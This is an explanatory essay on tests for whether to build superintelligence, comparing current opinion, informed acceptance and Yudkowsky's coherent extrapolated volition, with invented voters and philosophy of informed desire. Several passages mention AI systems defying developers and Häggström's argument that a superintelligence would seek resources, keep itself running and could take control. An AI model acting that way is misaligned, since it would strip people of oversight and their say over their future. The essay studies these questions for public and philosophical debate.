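# Extrapolated Volition and Broad Approval as Tests for Whether to Build Advanced AI

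## The question and the kinds of test

Superintelligence is AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet, but many leading AI companies say they aim to within the coming decade, according to the *Statement on Superintelligence*, an appeal from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies. The build decision is the choice between building superintelligence now, building it later and never building it.

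Some people hold that the decision to build superintelligence should depend on whether humanity wants it, or would at least find it acceptable. But "what humanity wants" could mean what people tell pollsters today, what they would accept once they understood the risks, or what they would wish for after years of thought. The same person can give a different answer in each case.

### Why the decision reaches everyone

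The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025) argues in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that a machine could far exceed humans in the abilities that matter for taking control of the world, since evolution is unlikely to have produced the highest possible intelligence in humans and thinking does not seem to need a biological brain. He thinks such a machine could arrive fairly soon, though he considers the timing open to reasonable debate. He warns that it may put other goals ahead of human welfare unless its makers manage to give it goals that fit human values.

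Häggström bases the last step partly on theoretical arguments that almost any final goal is compatible with high intelligence and gives a capable system reason to keep itself running and gather resources. The rest of the support comes from experiments and incidents in which existing AI systems misbehaved despite their developers' efforts to prevent it. If a superintelligence took control or killed everyone, people could not reverse the decision to build it and try again.

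The possible gains are on the same scale. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects that a superintelligence with suitable goals could cure all diseases, restore old bodies to youthful health and help governments avoid wars. He points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and that such deaths would continue without superintelligence. He therefore compares launching it to risky surgery on a patient whose heart disease will otherwise kill them, and rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette.

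Like the decision about surgery, the decision about building advanced AI has three options. A patient can refuse an operation, have it today, or wait for a better surgeon while the disease gets worse. Bostrom first compares launching at once with never launching, then considers when to launch. Delay gives researchers time to make the technology safer, but people keep dying of ordinary causes in the meantime.

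### Who decides at present

For now the companies largely set their own pace. In late November 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced that the company would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reported both steps, which Anthropic took voluntarily. A year earlier Amodei told a television interviewer that he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making these decisions. When the interviewer asked who had elected him and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, he replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025).

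Häggström illustrates the problem with a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives, and a bridge ahead has begun to lift. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes at a 1 percent risk of killing everyone in the car. You decline. Writing before OpenAI released GPT-5, Häggström compared the driver's choice with Altman's choice about that release. He grants that the benefits of a new AI model are much larger than five minutes, but eight billion lives are at stake, and nobody has a reliable figure for the probability of disaster. The driver also asked his passengers first, whereas Altman, Häggström writes, had asked few or none of the people whose lives he might be risking.

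The Manhattan Project's first atomic bomb test, in 1945, is a precedent. Physicists on the project had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them studied the problem and found ignition very unlikely, but recommended further work at the end of their report. The project went ahead with the test. The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but Häggström points out that the people in charge did not know this for certain when they took the risk on everyone's behalf.

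*AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, an essay on artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human-level abilities), concedes that inventors have always changed the world for people who had no say. It argues that AGI should be treated differently because it is likely to change more than earlier inventions did, spread faster, and have more permanent effects. The Future of Life Institute likewise objects that companies are proceeding without "broad public consent". It wants a prohibition that would stay in force until there is scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

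OpenAI's earlier post *Governance of superintelligence* gave two reasons for building the technology: it would lead to a much better world, and stopping it would be risky and difficult because the benefits are so large, the costs fall every year and the number of developers keeps growing. People who want a public test can accept that these are serious reasons but dispute that a developer's own weighing of them is enough to go ahead.

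### Whether to build, and what to aim at

Discussions of humanity's wishes often fail to separate whether anyone should build a superintelligence from what its alignment target should be. The alignment target is the goal or standard that the system should follow once it exists. Someone may favour building a superintelligence without a settled view of the target, or oppose building one despite firm views about the right target, perhaps because engineers don't know how to make a system follow it.

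Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist who has written about the dangers of superintelligence for more than two decades, and his co-author Nate Soares advise world leaders to decide first whether to rush ahead, and to leave for later what humanity should do with a superintelligence it could build safely. They give this advice in *Aligned to whom?*, a web page that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Because they expect a rushed superintelligence to kill everyone, they argue that people who disagree about religion, ethics and politics could still agree on a ban without first agreeing on whose values a future system should follow.

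Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the best-known proposal about humanity's deeper wishes, addresses the question of targets. It is Yudkowsky's idea that a superintelligence should act on the wishes people would agree on if they knew more, reasoned better and understood themselves better. Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, classifies CEV as a target in the title of its entry, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. The entry recommends CEV only to builders who are extremely confident that they can align a system on a complicated target. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004), which first set out the idea, likewise begins by supposing that a project has solved the technical problems, is about to set a superintelligence in motion, and needs something good for it to do.

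His design does let people's extrapolated volitions reject the whole arrangement, in which case the system would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down in an orderly way. This resembles a test for whether to build advanced AI. But the system that runs the check is itself an extremely capable AI, so somebody has already made much of the decision to build before the check produces a result.

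A good answer about what an advanced AI should aim for can also leave open whether to build it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, call it imperative to keep building smarter AI but also want limits on how far superintelligence may outstrip people. Their reason for the limits, quoted by Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, is that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". They add that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

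### Preference, acceptance, consent and aggregation

Four ordinary words do much of the work in tests of this kind, and a heart patient like Bostrom's can illustrate them all.

A preference is a ranking of one option above another. The patient may prefer tablets to surgery, and surgery to no treatment. Acceptance is the judgement that an outcome or a risk is tolerable. It is weaker than preference, since the patient can accept a 2 percent chance of dying in surgery while wishing that the tablets worked. Informed acceptance is acceptance by a person who has all the relevant information.

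Consent is permission that a person gives by doing something, such as signing a form. A patient who privately finds an operation tolerable but has signed nothing has accepted it without consenting. Consent is actual if the person has given it, and hypothetical if the person has not given it but would under stated conditions. When a surgeon asks an unconscious patient's family what the patient would have agreed to, the surgeon is asking about hypothetical consent.

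When more than one person has a say in a decision, their views have to be combined. Suppose the patient's four children must decide together, and two favour surgery, one opposes it and one is unsure. They need an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences or judgements into one collective verdict. Seth Baum (2020) observes in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* that elections and markets both do this, since people in a market vote with their money.

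A person's volition is what they would still want after their mistakes were corrected, as distinct from what they ask for. In an example from Arbital, a friend asks you for orange juice, but you find only lemonade in the refrigerator. You bring the lemonade because you judge that your friend would want it if they knew what was there. You have extrapolated your friend's volition by one small step. Full extrapolated volition takes many more such steps and describes what someone would want if they knew more, reasoned better and understood themselves better.

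### Three choices behind every test

Anyone who proposes a test for whether to build advanced AI has to choose whether it should depend on people's current opinion, their informed acceptance or their extrapolated volition. Polls can measure current opinion directly. The other two describe what people would think under conditions that do not yet hold, so somebody has to create those conditions or predict the result.

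The proposer must also set an approval threshold, the share of people who must hold that attitude for the condition to be met. The threshold could be a simple majority, unanimity, or near-universal buy-in, which requires almost everyone to agree but does not let a small share of dissenters block the decision.

Finally, a test needs to specify what happens by default if support falls short. Building might stay prohibited until opinion changes, or the question might be asked again after a fixed number of years. If the vote were only advisory, the companies would be free to carry on as before.

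Baum drew up a similar list for alignment targets. Designers who want an AI to follow society's views must decide whose views to include (he calls this standing), how to find out what those views are, and how to combine them. He argues that they can't leave these choices to the process itself, because it can't start until somebody has made them. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when electorates of men voted to give it to them. The same problem arises in setting a threshold for the build decision, since people voting on how large a majority to require already need a rule for deciding that vote.

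Four examples show how much the combinations can differ. CEV, if applied to the build decision, would count extrapolated volitions, require strong agreement without strong opposition instead of a fixed share, and default to shutdown. An "acceptable if fully informed" test would count informed acceptance, might require it from nearly everyone, and would leave superintelligence unbuilt until that many people would accept it. A referendum counts the actual opinions of those who vote, usually requires a simple majority, and keeps the status quo if the proposal fails. A veto for every person requires actual consent from all, so a single refusal prevents building.

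### How the tests can disagree

Ana, an invented voter, opposes building superintelligence today, mainly because she distrusts the companies. If she spent six months studying the evidence, she would still worry about the risk but would find it tolerable, because her father has Alzheimer's disease and superintelligence might lead to a cure. If she then reflected for decades, she would regret having accepted the risk, because she would conclude that people had given up running their own affairs and that the cures did not make up for it.

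Ana votes no in a referendum. She counts as a yes on a test of informed acceptance, but as a no on a test of extrapolated volition, for a reason unrelated to her distrust of companies. If every person has a veto, her refusal today blocks advanced AI for the whole world, whatever she would think later.

Now put Ana in a town of 100 people. Forty of them reason as she does. Another 40 favour building today and would go on favouring it however much they learned and reflected. Fifteen favour it today and would still accept it after studying the evidence, but would come to regret it after long reflection. The last five would refuse under any conditions. Counting heads gives the following results:

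| Attitude that counts | In favour | Simple majority | 90 percent | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual opinion today | 55 | Build | Falls short | Falls short |
| Informed acceptance | 95 | Build | Build | Falls short |
| Extrapolated volition | 40 | Falls short | Falls short | Falls short |

The same 100 people can therefore approve or reject building, depending on which attitude counts and how many of them must share it. If too few people share it, what happens depends on the default. Suppose the town counts today's opinions and requires 90 percent support, so the 55 supporters are too few. If the default is that nobody builds, the 45 opponents get their way. If the default leaves the choice to companies that want to build, the opponents lose despite the high threshold.

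## What one person would want if fully informed

Ana's town gave tidy results because every resident had one definite informed opinion and one definite opinion after long reflection. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether real people have such definite opinions. Most of them were asking what is good for a person rather than discussing superintelligence, but any test that counts informed or extrapolated wishes depends on people having them.

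### Fred and the two boxes

Yudkowsky introduces volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. Fred guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is to have box B, because he wants the diamond and would have chosen B if he had known where it was. In Yudkowsky's view, a friend who gives Fred box A just because he asked for it has not helped him.

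Knowing Fred's volition doesn't settle what to do about it. The friend could tell Fred where the diamond is, open both boxes, hand him box B, secretly move the diamond into box A, or let him choose badly so that he takes more care next time. Likewise, a correct prediction that people would favour superintelligence if they knew more doesn't settle whether to build it. The prediction might be a reason to inform them and ask again, but it might also tempt a developer to go ahead without asking.

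In the box example, Fred lacks only one fact. Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what he would want the code of a well-meaning AI to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of education and answers to moral questions he can't yet put into words. Different possible future Freds would probably write different AIs, and today's Fred might not recognise himself in any of them. But some of his present wishes still apply. Even though he doesn't know what a paperclip is, he would not want a machine to turn the solar system into paperclips.

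The decision to build advanced AI raises both kinds of question. Working out whether people want a machine to kill their families takes no more extrapolation than the box example, but it takes much more to work out whether they would accept a 5 percent chance of that in exchange for an end to most diseases.

### From impartial observer to informed advisor

Roderick Firth (1952) proposed in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under certain conditions. This observer knows every non-moral fact and can picture all of them vividly at once. The observer has no personal stake, no passions about particular people and no inconsistent attitudes, but is otherwise a normal human being.

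Firth's observer is not any particular person. If two people disagree about whether building superintelligence is right, at least one of them is wrong about how the observer would react, and polling more people would not help settle the disagreement. In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser and Chris Williamson warn against confusing this theory with theories about what is good for one individual. A test of what humanity wants needs a theory of individual good, because it must start from each person's own attitudes.

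In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt described a procedure he called cognitive psychotherapy, which involves no therapist. It consists of "confronting desires with relevant information, by repeatedly representing it", in an ideally vivid way and at an appropriate time. A person's desire is rational if it would "survive or be produced by" this procedure when that person goes through it carefully, and irrational if it would not survive. Brandt excluded the influence of prestige, value-laden language, rewards, punishments and artificially induced moods, so that only facts and logic could change the desire.

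Some desires form so early in life that no facts will change them, and Brandt accepted that these count as rational. James Sennett, in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, thinks this is a serious mistake. The definition would also cover an alcoholic who still craves a drink despite knowing that drinking lost him his family, job and friends. Attitudes to technology can be just as fixed. If someone has dreaded machines since childhood and no evidence would change that, their aversion to superintelligence is rational on Brandt's definition, and so is an enthusiast's desire for it if that is equally fixed. Counting both might be acceptable in a test meant to respect people's own attitudes, but the result would not necessarily reflect good judgement.

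Peter Railton (1986) recast the informed self as an advisor to the actual one. In the formula that Muehlhauser and Williamson quote, a person's good is "what he would want himself to want" if he looked at his present situation with full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances. He must also reason without error, including about how to achieve his own ends.

Muehlhauser and Williamson explain the change with an example. Someone who wants to see a film at the cinema should look up the session times. A fully informed version of that person already knows the times, so doesn't want to look them up. If we counted what the informed self wants for itself, checking the times would therefore be worthless. But the informed self would want the actual person to check them, which is the sensible answer.

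A fully informed Ana, who already knew whether an AI design was safe, would have no use for five more years of safety research. She could still want the actual Ana, who does not know, to insist on those five years. A test based on what the informed Ana wanted for herself would wrongly imply that the actual Ana has no interest in delay.

If the informed Ana could pass on her knowledge, nobody would need to do the research. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, argues that the advisor cannot reasonably want a person to want something that would be irrational from that person's perspective. The advice must be limited to what the advisor could reliably convey. Nobody deciding whether to build advanced AI receives messages from an informed self, which favours advice that people could act on with the evidence they have.

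Most of these theories also leave out some of what an informed person wants. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, notes that they traditionally allow for people knowingly sacrificing their own good, so a person's informed desires need not all concern that good. For example, an 80-year-old might stand to gain years of healthy life from superintelligence but, if fully informed, oppose it for her grandchildren's sake. She would count as a yes in a test of her well-being but as a no in a test of her overall judgement. Anyone designing a test for whether to build advanced AI has to say which of the two it measures.

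### Whether there is one way to be fully informed

Brandt's phrase "ideally vivid" suggests that there is one best way to take in a fact, which J. David Velleman doubted in *Brandt's Definition of Good* (1988). The same facts can reach a person in words, pictures or figures, and each version can be vivid but move them differently. A person might read that superintelligence carries a 3 percent chance of killing everyone, or that this amounts to 240 million expected deaths, or might watch a film about the last day of one family. All three could be accurate, and it is hard to see what would make one of them ideal.

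Arbital gives a small example of this problem, in which someone prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. A helper could ask what this person would want after learning that their preferences are circular. If the answer varied wildly with the exact explanation, the helper could fall back on something simpler, such as letting the person choose their own toppings and only checking that the pizza isn't poisonous. Doing so concedes much of Velleman's argument, since there may be no informed preference to find when the wording decides the answer. But it also limits the harm, because the person would want to avoid poison however the explanation was worded.

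Connie Rosati (1995) raised a different difficulty, which Norlin (1995) describes in a review of her article. A person can taste liquorice and peach ice cream and compare them without becoming someone else. But normal people can fully appreciate life as someone who is alert to other people's feelings, or as someone who stubbornly ignores them, only if they already have the right sensibilities. Rosati argued that an advisor who could appreciate both lives would have to be so changeable that it would have no personality of its own with which to prefer either.

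Norlin replies that Rosati shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine, not that it is impossible. He adds that her argument applies to theories that require an informed person to know all the facts, but not to those that require her to know only everything she is capable of knowing. Supporters of a test for the build decision can adopt this weaker standard without losing much. But a world with superintelligence might well change what people care about, which makes the choice more like the one between Rosati's two lives than one between two flavours of ice cream.

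Rosati also doubted that people would care what their advisors wanted. To understand how much a woman's blunt remarks hurt her friends, her advisor needs empathy. If the woman has none, the advice may not move her. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed version of her would like her to. In *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, Beaulieu answers that a person's ideals are already part of what motivates her. The advice can therefore appeal to the blunt woman's own motives if she wishes she were kinder, but Rosati's objection still applies if she doesn't.

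### Comparing lives that nobody can lead together

Even if there were only one way to be fully informed, the informed self would still have to compare the options. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this made the whole approach unworkable. He held that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make it impossible to experience another without bias. For example, a person who had experienced several of their possible first kisses could not experience another as somebody who had never been kissed.

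He considered a way round this, in which the informed self lives each life in turn, loses its memory after each one, and recovers all the memories at the end. But suddenly remembering a life alongside hundreds of others may be very unlike having lived it. The process might also drive the informed self mad. Stipulating that it stays sane may not help, because anyone similar enough to the original person to speak for them might lose their mind.

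Direct experience is probably less important for some choices than for others. Most people can judge that heroin addiction would be bad for them without experiencing it, and experiencing it might make their judgement worse by giving them a craving for the drug. The same may hold for a comfortable life in which machines make all the important decisions. People who had grown used to such a life might approve of it, but it is not obvious that their approval should outweigh the objections of people who had not.

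Sobel also worried that an advisor used to a far better existence might consider the actual person better off dead. Muehlhauser and Williamson explain that the advisor might see an ordinary life as people see their own prospects after severe brain damage, and judge it by how much worse it is than the advisor's own. Such an advisor could instead recommend improving the actual life, but the bias would still distort a test of whether to build advanced AI.

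Suppose death has a value of 0 and a wonderful life with superintelligence has a value of 100. An advisor who rates ordinary life at 60 should accept the gamble if the chance of death is below 40 percent. An advisor who has come to rate ordinary life at 5 should accept it if the chance is below 95 percent. The two agree about the dangers of the technology and differ only in how much they value the life people already have.

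In 2009 Sobel still thought that theories based on informed desires were the most plausible accounts of well-being available, though he granted that serious objections remained.

### Why informed wishes should have authority

In *Why Idealize?*, David Enoch (2005) assumed for the sake of argument that informed desires give the right answers. He asked why a theorist who thinks a person's own desires determine their good should use informed desires instead of actual ones. Charging a watch's batteries and cleaning its mechanism makes sense, he argued, because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, it would always be correct and cleaning it would be pointless. Improving people's desires likewise seems to presuppose that what is good for them doesn't depend on their desires, which these theorists deny.

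Sobel replied that there are independent facts for the improvement to capture, namely what each option would be like. For example, someone testing which ice cream flavour a person likes best might cleanse the person's palate between samples, make sure they are equally hungry each time and vary the order of the flavours. These steps give the taster a more accurate impression of each flavour, and the tester needs no prior view about which one ought to win. On Sobel's account, a desire that rests on a false picture of something is not really a desire for that thing as it is. *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook* replied to Sobel.

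Much depends on why informed opinion is supposed to matter to the decision whether to build superintelligence. If building it is right or wrong whatever people think, their informed opinion is good evidence of which it is, but better evidence could outweigh it. If their opinion matters because the decision is theirs to make, then Enoch's question of why we shouldn't go by what they want now applies directly.

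Sobel's answer works here, but only for changes that give people a more accurate picture of the options. Correcting Ana's beliefs about the companies would qualify. Making her kinder, or more the person she wishes she were, would need further justification, and Yudkowsky's CEV includes such changes. Sobel also accepts that his justification weakens as the procedure's forecast becomes less accurate. Nobody can now tell Ana with any confidence what life alongside superintelligence would be like. At best, she can be given a forecast that states its uncertainty, and a verdict based on it deserves correspondingly less authority.

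### Letting several versions vote

Muehlhauser and Williamson think that these objections are less serious for Yudkowsky's project than for the philosophers' theories. Someone who defines a person's good as what an informed advisor would want needs the definition to work in every case, but an AI that uses extrapolation to estimate what a person values can tolerate some error, as long as the result is good enough to act on.

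They apply this to the problem Sobel called "too many voices". Informed versions of Ana at 30 and at 60 may give conflicting advice. Picking one seems arbitrary. Combining their advice requires a way to trade off their preferences, and anyone who claims that they would agree has to argue for it.

Building on an idea of Bostrom's, they suggest simulating many versions of the same person, which start from different moments in the person's life and develop along different paths. Some of these versions then sit in a parliament, where they vote and make deals. A version that cares intensely about one question can trade away its vote on others. No member has to live every life, so none needs amnesia, and the members settle their conflicts by voting.

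Muehlhauser and Williamson admit that the advisors might still look down on ordinary lives. No member will have experienced everything, so members may misjudge parts of their own lives. Choosing the members is also difficult. If most of a person's possible lives would drive them insane, a random selection could produce a mostly insane parliament. And whoever runs accurate simulations of people might have obligations to those simulations.

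The proposal guarantees an answer, provided someone supplies a rule for ties. But whoever selects the members and writes the voting rules has a lot of influence over it. Most selections might agree on an everyday question, but if a person's possible selves split evenly on whether to build superintelligence, the choice of a few members could decide whether that person counts for or against it.

### The same evidence in a different order

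Muehlhauser and Williamson distinguish an idealised person, who simply has the ideal qualities, from an extrapolated person, who is the result of putting the actual person through a series of changes. The order of those changes can affect the result.

Tomas, another invented voter, thinks superintelligence would have a 10 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. He agrees to read two folders. The benefits folder describes the expected medical gains and evidence that safety methods are improving. The risks folder describes AI systems that defied their developers and arguments that superintelligence would be hard to control.

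Tomas's estimate of the danger should not depend on which folder he opens first. Suppose he starts at 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, and the evidence in the risks folder ought to triple those odds while the evidence in the benefits folder ought to halve them. Whichever he reads first, he ends at odds of 1.5 to 9, or about 14 percent, because the order of multiplication doesn't matter. If he reached a different estimate when he switched the order, he would have made a mistake that a fully informed version of him could correct.

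He also has to decide how much risk he will accept, and his answer depends on what he reads first. If he starts with the benefits, he spends a week picturing his wife free of Parkinson's disease, and then reads about the risks as something he must accept to get a cure he already longs for. He accepts a risk of up to 20 percent. If he starts with the risks, he spends the week picturing the deaths of everyone he knows, is then suspicious of the promised cures, and accepts a risk of no more than 8 percent.

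| | Benefits first | Risks first |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated risk of catastrophe | 14 percent | 14 percent |
| Highest risk he would accept | 20 percent | 8 percent |
| Verdict | Build | Do not build |

Both versions of Tomas have read the same pages, agree about the facts, and have made no errors of arithmetic or logic. An ice cream tester would vary the order and cleanse his palate, but Tomas can't unread a folder. Brandt's insistence on repetition might help, since Tomas could reread both folders until his answer stopped changing. If he then settled on a limit of 12 percent whichever folder he had read first, the order would have had only a temporary effect. If the limits stayed at 20 and 8, it is hard to see what further fact about Tomas could show that either limit was his real informed view.

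A test could then return no verdict. Yudkowsky designed his system to do this when people's volitions are too unpredictable (he calls this spread) or too contradictory. The AI leaves the question pending and calls a programmer, suspends itself or shuts down safely. In a test of whether to build advanced AI, Tomas would count neither for nor against, and the test would need a rule for people like him.

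The simulator could also report a probability. Yudkowsky allows that someone may predictably have a 30 percent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. A simulator could run Tomas through the evidence a thousand times in random order and report that he approved in 620 of the runs. The figure would depend on how the simulator chose the orders. Ten documents can come in more than 3.6 million different orders, and nothing about Tomas determines how often each should turn up. A figure of 62 percent also wouldn't mean that he was mildly in favour, because he might be enthusiastic in 620 runs and appalled in the other 380.

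The most risk Tomas would accept is between 8 and 20 percent, depending on the order in which he reads the folders. Reporting that range would preserve more of what the two readings have in common. If the estimated risk is 14 percent, the test gives no clear answer about whether he approves. If safety research later lowered the estimate to 5 percent, he would approve whichever folder he read first.

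## Coherent extrapolated volition, step by step

Tomas reaches opposite verdicts on superintelligence depending on which folder he reads first. CEV would extrapolate the volition of everyone alive, and Yudkowsky expected many of the answers to be as unclear as Tomas's, so much of the proposal concerns what the AI should do with them.

He calls the procedure that estimates a person's volition a "dynamic". It would start from a detailed model of the person's mind, perhaps a complete readout of their brain state. It would then predict how their views would change if they learned new facts, thought for a year or matured for another fifty years. He thinks that nobody could write such a procedure by ordinary programming and that developers would have to teach it to an AI that was already generally intelligent.

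### The definition, clause by clause

Yudkowsky defines CEV, "in poetic terms", as humanity's wish under a string of conditions, and then explains each condition.

"Knew more" covers mistakes of fact, such as Fred asking for the wrong box. The case is harder if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, or to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, but would be indignant to find box A empty. Knowing where the diamond is doesn't tell a helper what this Fred wants.

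"Thought faster" covers better reasoning as well as quicker reasoning. For example, someone might plan to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but after another week of thought they would find, and prefer, a method that needs only three ropes and a teddy bear.

The phrase "were more the people we wished we were" allows for changes of character. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred has decided to murder Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. If his hatred faded, the plan would horrify him. Yudkowsky concludes that killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

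Fred could know every relevant fact and still hate Steve, so this clause needs its own justification. In Yudkowsky's analogy, Fred would regret the murder once he had outgrown his hatred, just as he would regret choosing box A once he knew where the diamond was. If people could routinely alter their own characters, we would probably treat both regrets the same way. The analogy works less well for someone whose hopes for herself conflict. Ana might wish she were bolder about new technology and also more protective of her family, and it is hard to see how to decide which wish should shape the extrapolated Ana.

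The phrase "had grown up farther together" means that the extrapolation includes people's influence on one another. Real people change by living and arguing with others, so a person extrapolated alone would resemble someone raised in isolation. The AI would therefore have to predict these interactions too, though it could leave out some influences, such as that of the worst television.

The remaining clauses concern what the AI does with the results. It acts only "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges", so if the future depends on a decision humanity has not yet made, it keeps the options open and waits. It also acts only "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere", which requires a way to weigh one person's wishes against another's.

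"Extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated" gives people a say over which of their desires count. The AI would first work out whether Fred wants his hatred of Steve to count, and then what he wants done. "Interpreted as we wish that interpreted" allows the procedure to rewrite or replace itself if people's volitions favour that.

### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky described three ways an extrapolation can be a poor guide to action. He called his measures of these ad hoc and expected to replace them with something more elegant.

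Spread is unpredictability. For example, someone may be equally likely to settle in Detroit or Salt Lake City, and no amount of modelling can predict which. Extrapolating their wish to be a better person can reduce the spread, if a nicer version of them would predictably move to Australia. It can also increase the spread if they don't know what kind of person they want to be, because they are then unpredictable on every question that depends on it.

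Muddle is self-contradiction in what a person wants. For example, a muddled person would not want a banana if you gave them one tomorrow, but would complain that they had wanted one if you didn't. Better prediction doesn't help, because the AI can already foresee both reactions.

Distance is the difficulty of explaining a volition to the person who supposedly has it. Fred's wish for box B is at a short distance, since he would agree as soon as someone told him about the diamond. His wish not to kill Steve is at a medium distance, since he would need long education and argument to see it, though it would then seem obvious. A volition is at a long distance if the person, as they are now, would find it incomprehensible.

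Yudkowsky argues that people helping others should extrapolate only a short distance from what those others currently want, because people extrapolate badly and are too fond of running others' lives for their own good. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, that settles the matter, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. The same standard would rule out a company's claim that a wiser public would approve of its plans. Yudkowsky makes an exception for CEV because he thinks a sufficiently capable AI could extrapolate much more reliably than people can and would not share their urge to meddle.

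### How agreement becomes action

In the 2004 paper, extrapolated volitions are coherent when many of them strongly agree, with little spread or muddle on the question and no strong opposition. Coherence increases when more people agree, feel more strongly and hold more settled views. A weak, muddled preference held by 60 percent of humanity might therefore lose to a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent.

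Yudkowsky gives no formula, but a crude one shows how this could happen. It scores each person's wish from 0 to 10 for strength and clarity combined, then adds up the scores on each side. In a town of 100 people, sixty supporters who score 1 each total 60, and ten opponents who score 8 each total 80, so the opponents prevail. If the supporters scored 3 each, they would total 180 and win if the two totals were simply compared. But Yudkowsky also wanted opposition to be easier to create than agreement. If the rule tripled the opponents' total to 240, they would still block the proposal.

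The AI also needs less agreement to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Yudkowsky writes that it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that people's very distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive could understand. He thinks this would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. Distance, spread and muddle all weaken the case for an action faster than they weaken the case against it.

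This caution makes most sense when preventing something does little harm and leaves people free to change their minds. Nobody loses much if a cheesecake survives for no good reason. But blocking a cure for cancer because of a faint warning from the distant future would lead to deaths that no later change of mind could undo. The rule treats both as cases of preventing something, so its bias towards "no" can favour the more harmful option.

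Yudkowsky partly withdrew these rules in the same paper, about two days after writing them, because he realised he had been designing two things at once. One was a "Nice Place to Live", a lasting arrangement with a few background rules simple enough for everyone to learn. The other was a starting procedure that humanity would use to choose what came next. Caution and compromise suit a lasting arrangement, but in a starting procedure they could make the programmers' first attempt almost impossible to replace, since any large improvement would need nearly everyone's agreement.

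A group that must compromise on everything must also compromise on whether to stop compromising. To avoid this, Yudkowsky suggested that a sufficiently strong win should be able to rewrite the starting procedure completely. The rules about coherence and influence could remain only if they didn't block such a change. He left both versions in the paper to show that he was still working on the problem, and added that in 2005 he might scrap CEV entirely.

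### A starting procedure with an exit

The main job of the starting procedure, or "initial dynamic", is to find out what humanity would want to run in its place. The successor might be another AI, a legislature, a constitution or something nobody has thought of. Yudkowsky hoped this would make the programmers' mistakes less serious. Their version would have to be good enough to identify the successor, but the successor could then correct its flaws.

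This is also why he starts with humanity's shared volition rather than granting each person their own. Under a system of individual wishes, no person's volition could change the rules for how those wishes affect one another, so any error in the rules would be permanent. A shared volition could later hand everything over to individuals, but he did not think a system of individual wishes could ever change into a shared one.

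The exit lets people's extrapolated volitions replace the system or shut it down. Yudkowsky regards it as part of the definition, since an AI that did what people wanted would have to stop if they wanted it to stop. In one of his examples, the AI learns to predict people very well and then predicts that they would not want a machine without an immortal soul to predict them. He also writes that "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now," so the exit covers later regret that can be predicted.

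But an AI that extrapolates people badly may also be wrong about whether they want it to stop. Yudkowsky therefore considered an outside check by a "Last Judge", a person who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or stop it. The programmers could also shut the project down before the final launch, but they could not adjust the result to suit themselves.

A team that keeps using an off switch and redefining volition until it likes the result has in effect chosen the result, so Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts and considers sixteen far too many. A judge who holds the switch might also stop a good outcome. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 looking at the year 2000, and even most abolitionists among them would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

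### What the Arbital version changed

Arbital's later entry defines CEV as what existing people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could think as fast as the AI and consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. In the terms of 2004, this adds a lot of distance, because a person who knows everything a superintelligence knows is much further from their present self than one who has thought for an extra year. The new list has no counterpart to "had grown up farther together". Without that condition, the AI no longer has to make some very difficult predictions, but the definition also loses something that might have brought people's wishes closer together.

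Arbital uses Bostrom's parliament to weigh wishes, this time with different people as its members instead of different versions of one person. Vegans, for example, would not need to seize control of the system to protect animals, because they could use most of their influence on that question and few other people would care strongly about being allowed to hurt animals. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts that one version of this parliament would give dangerous power to hostile minorities.

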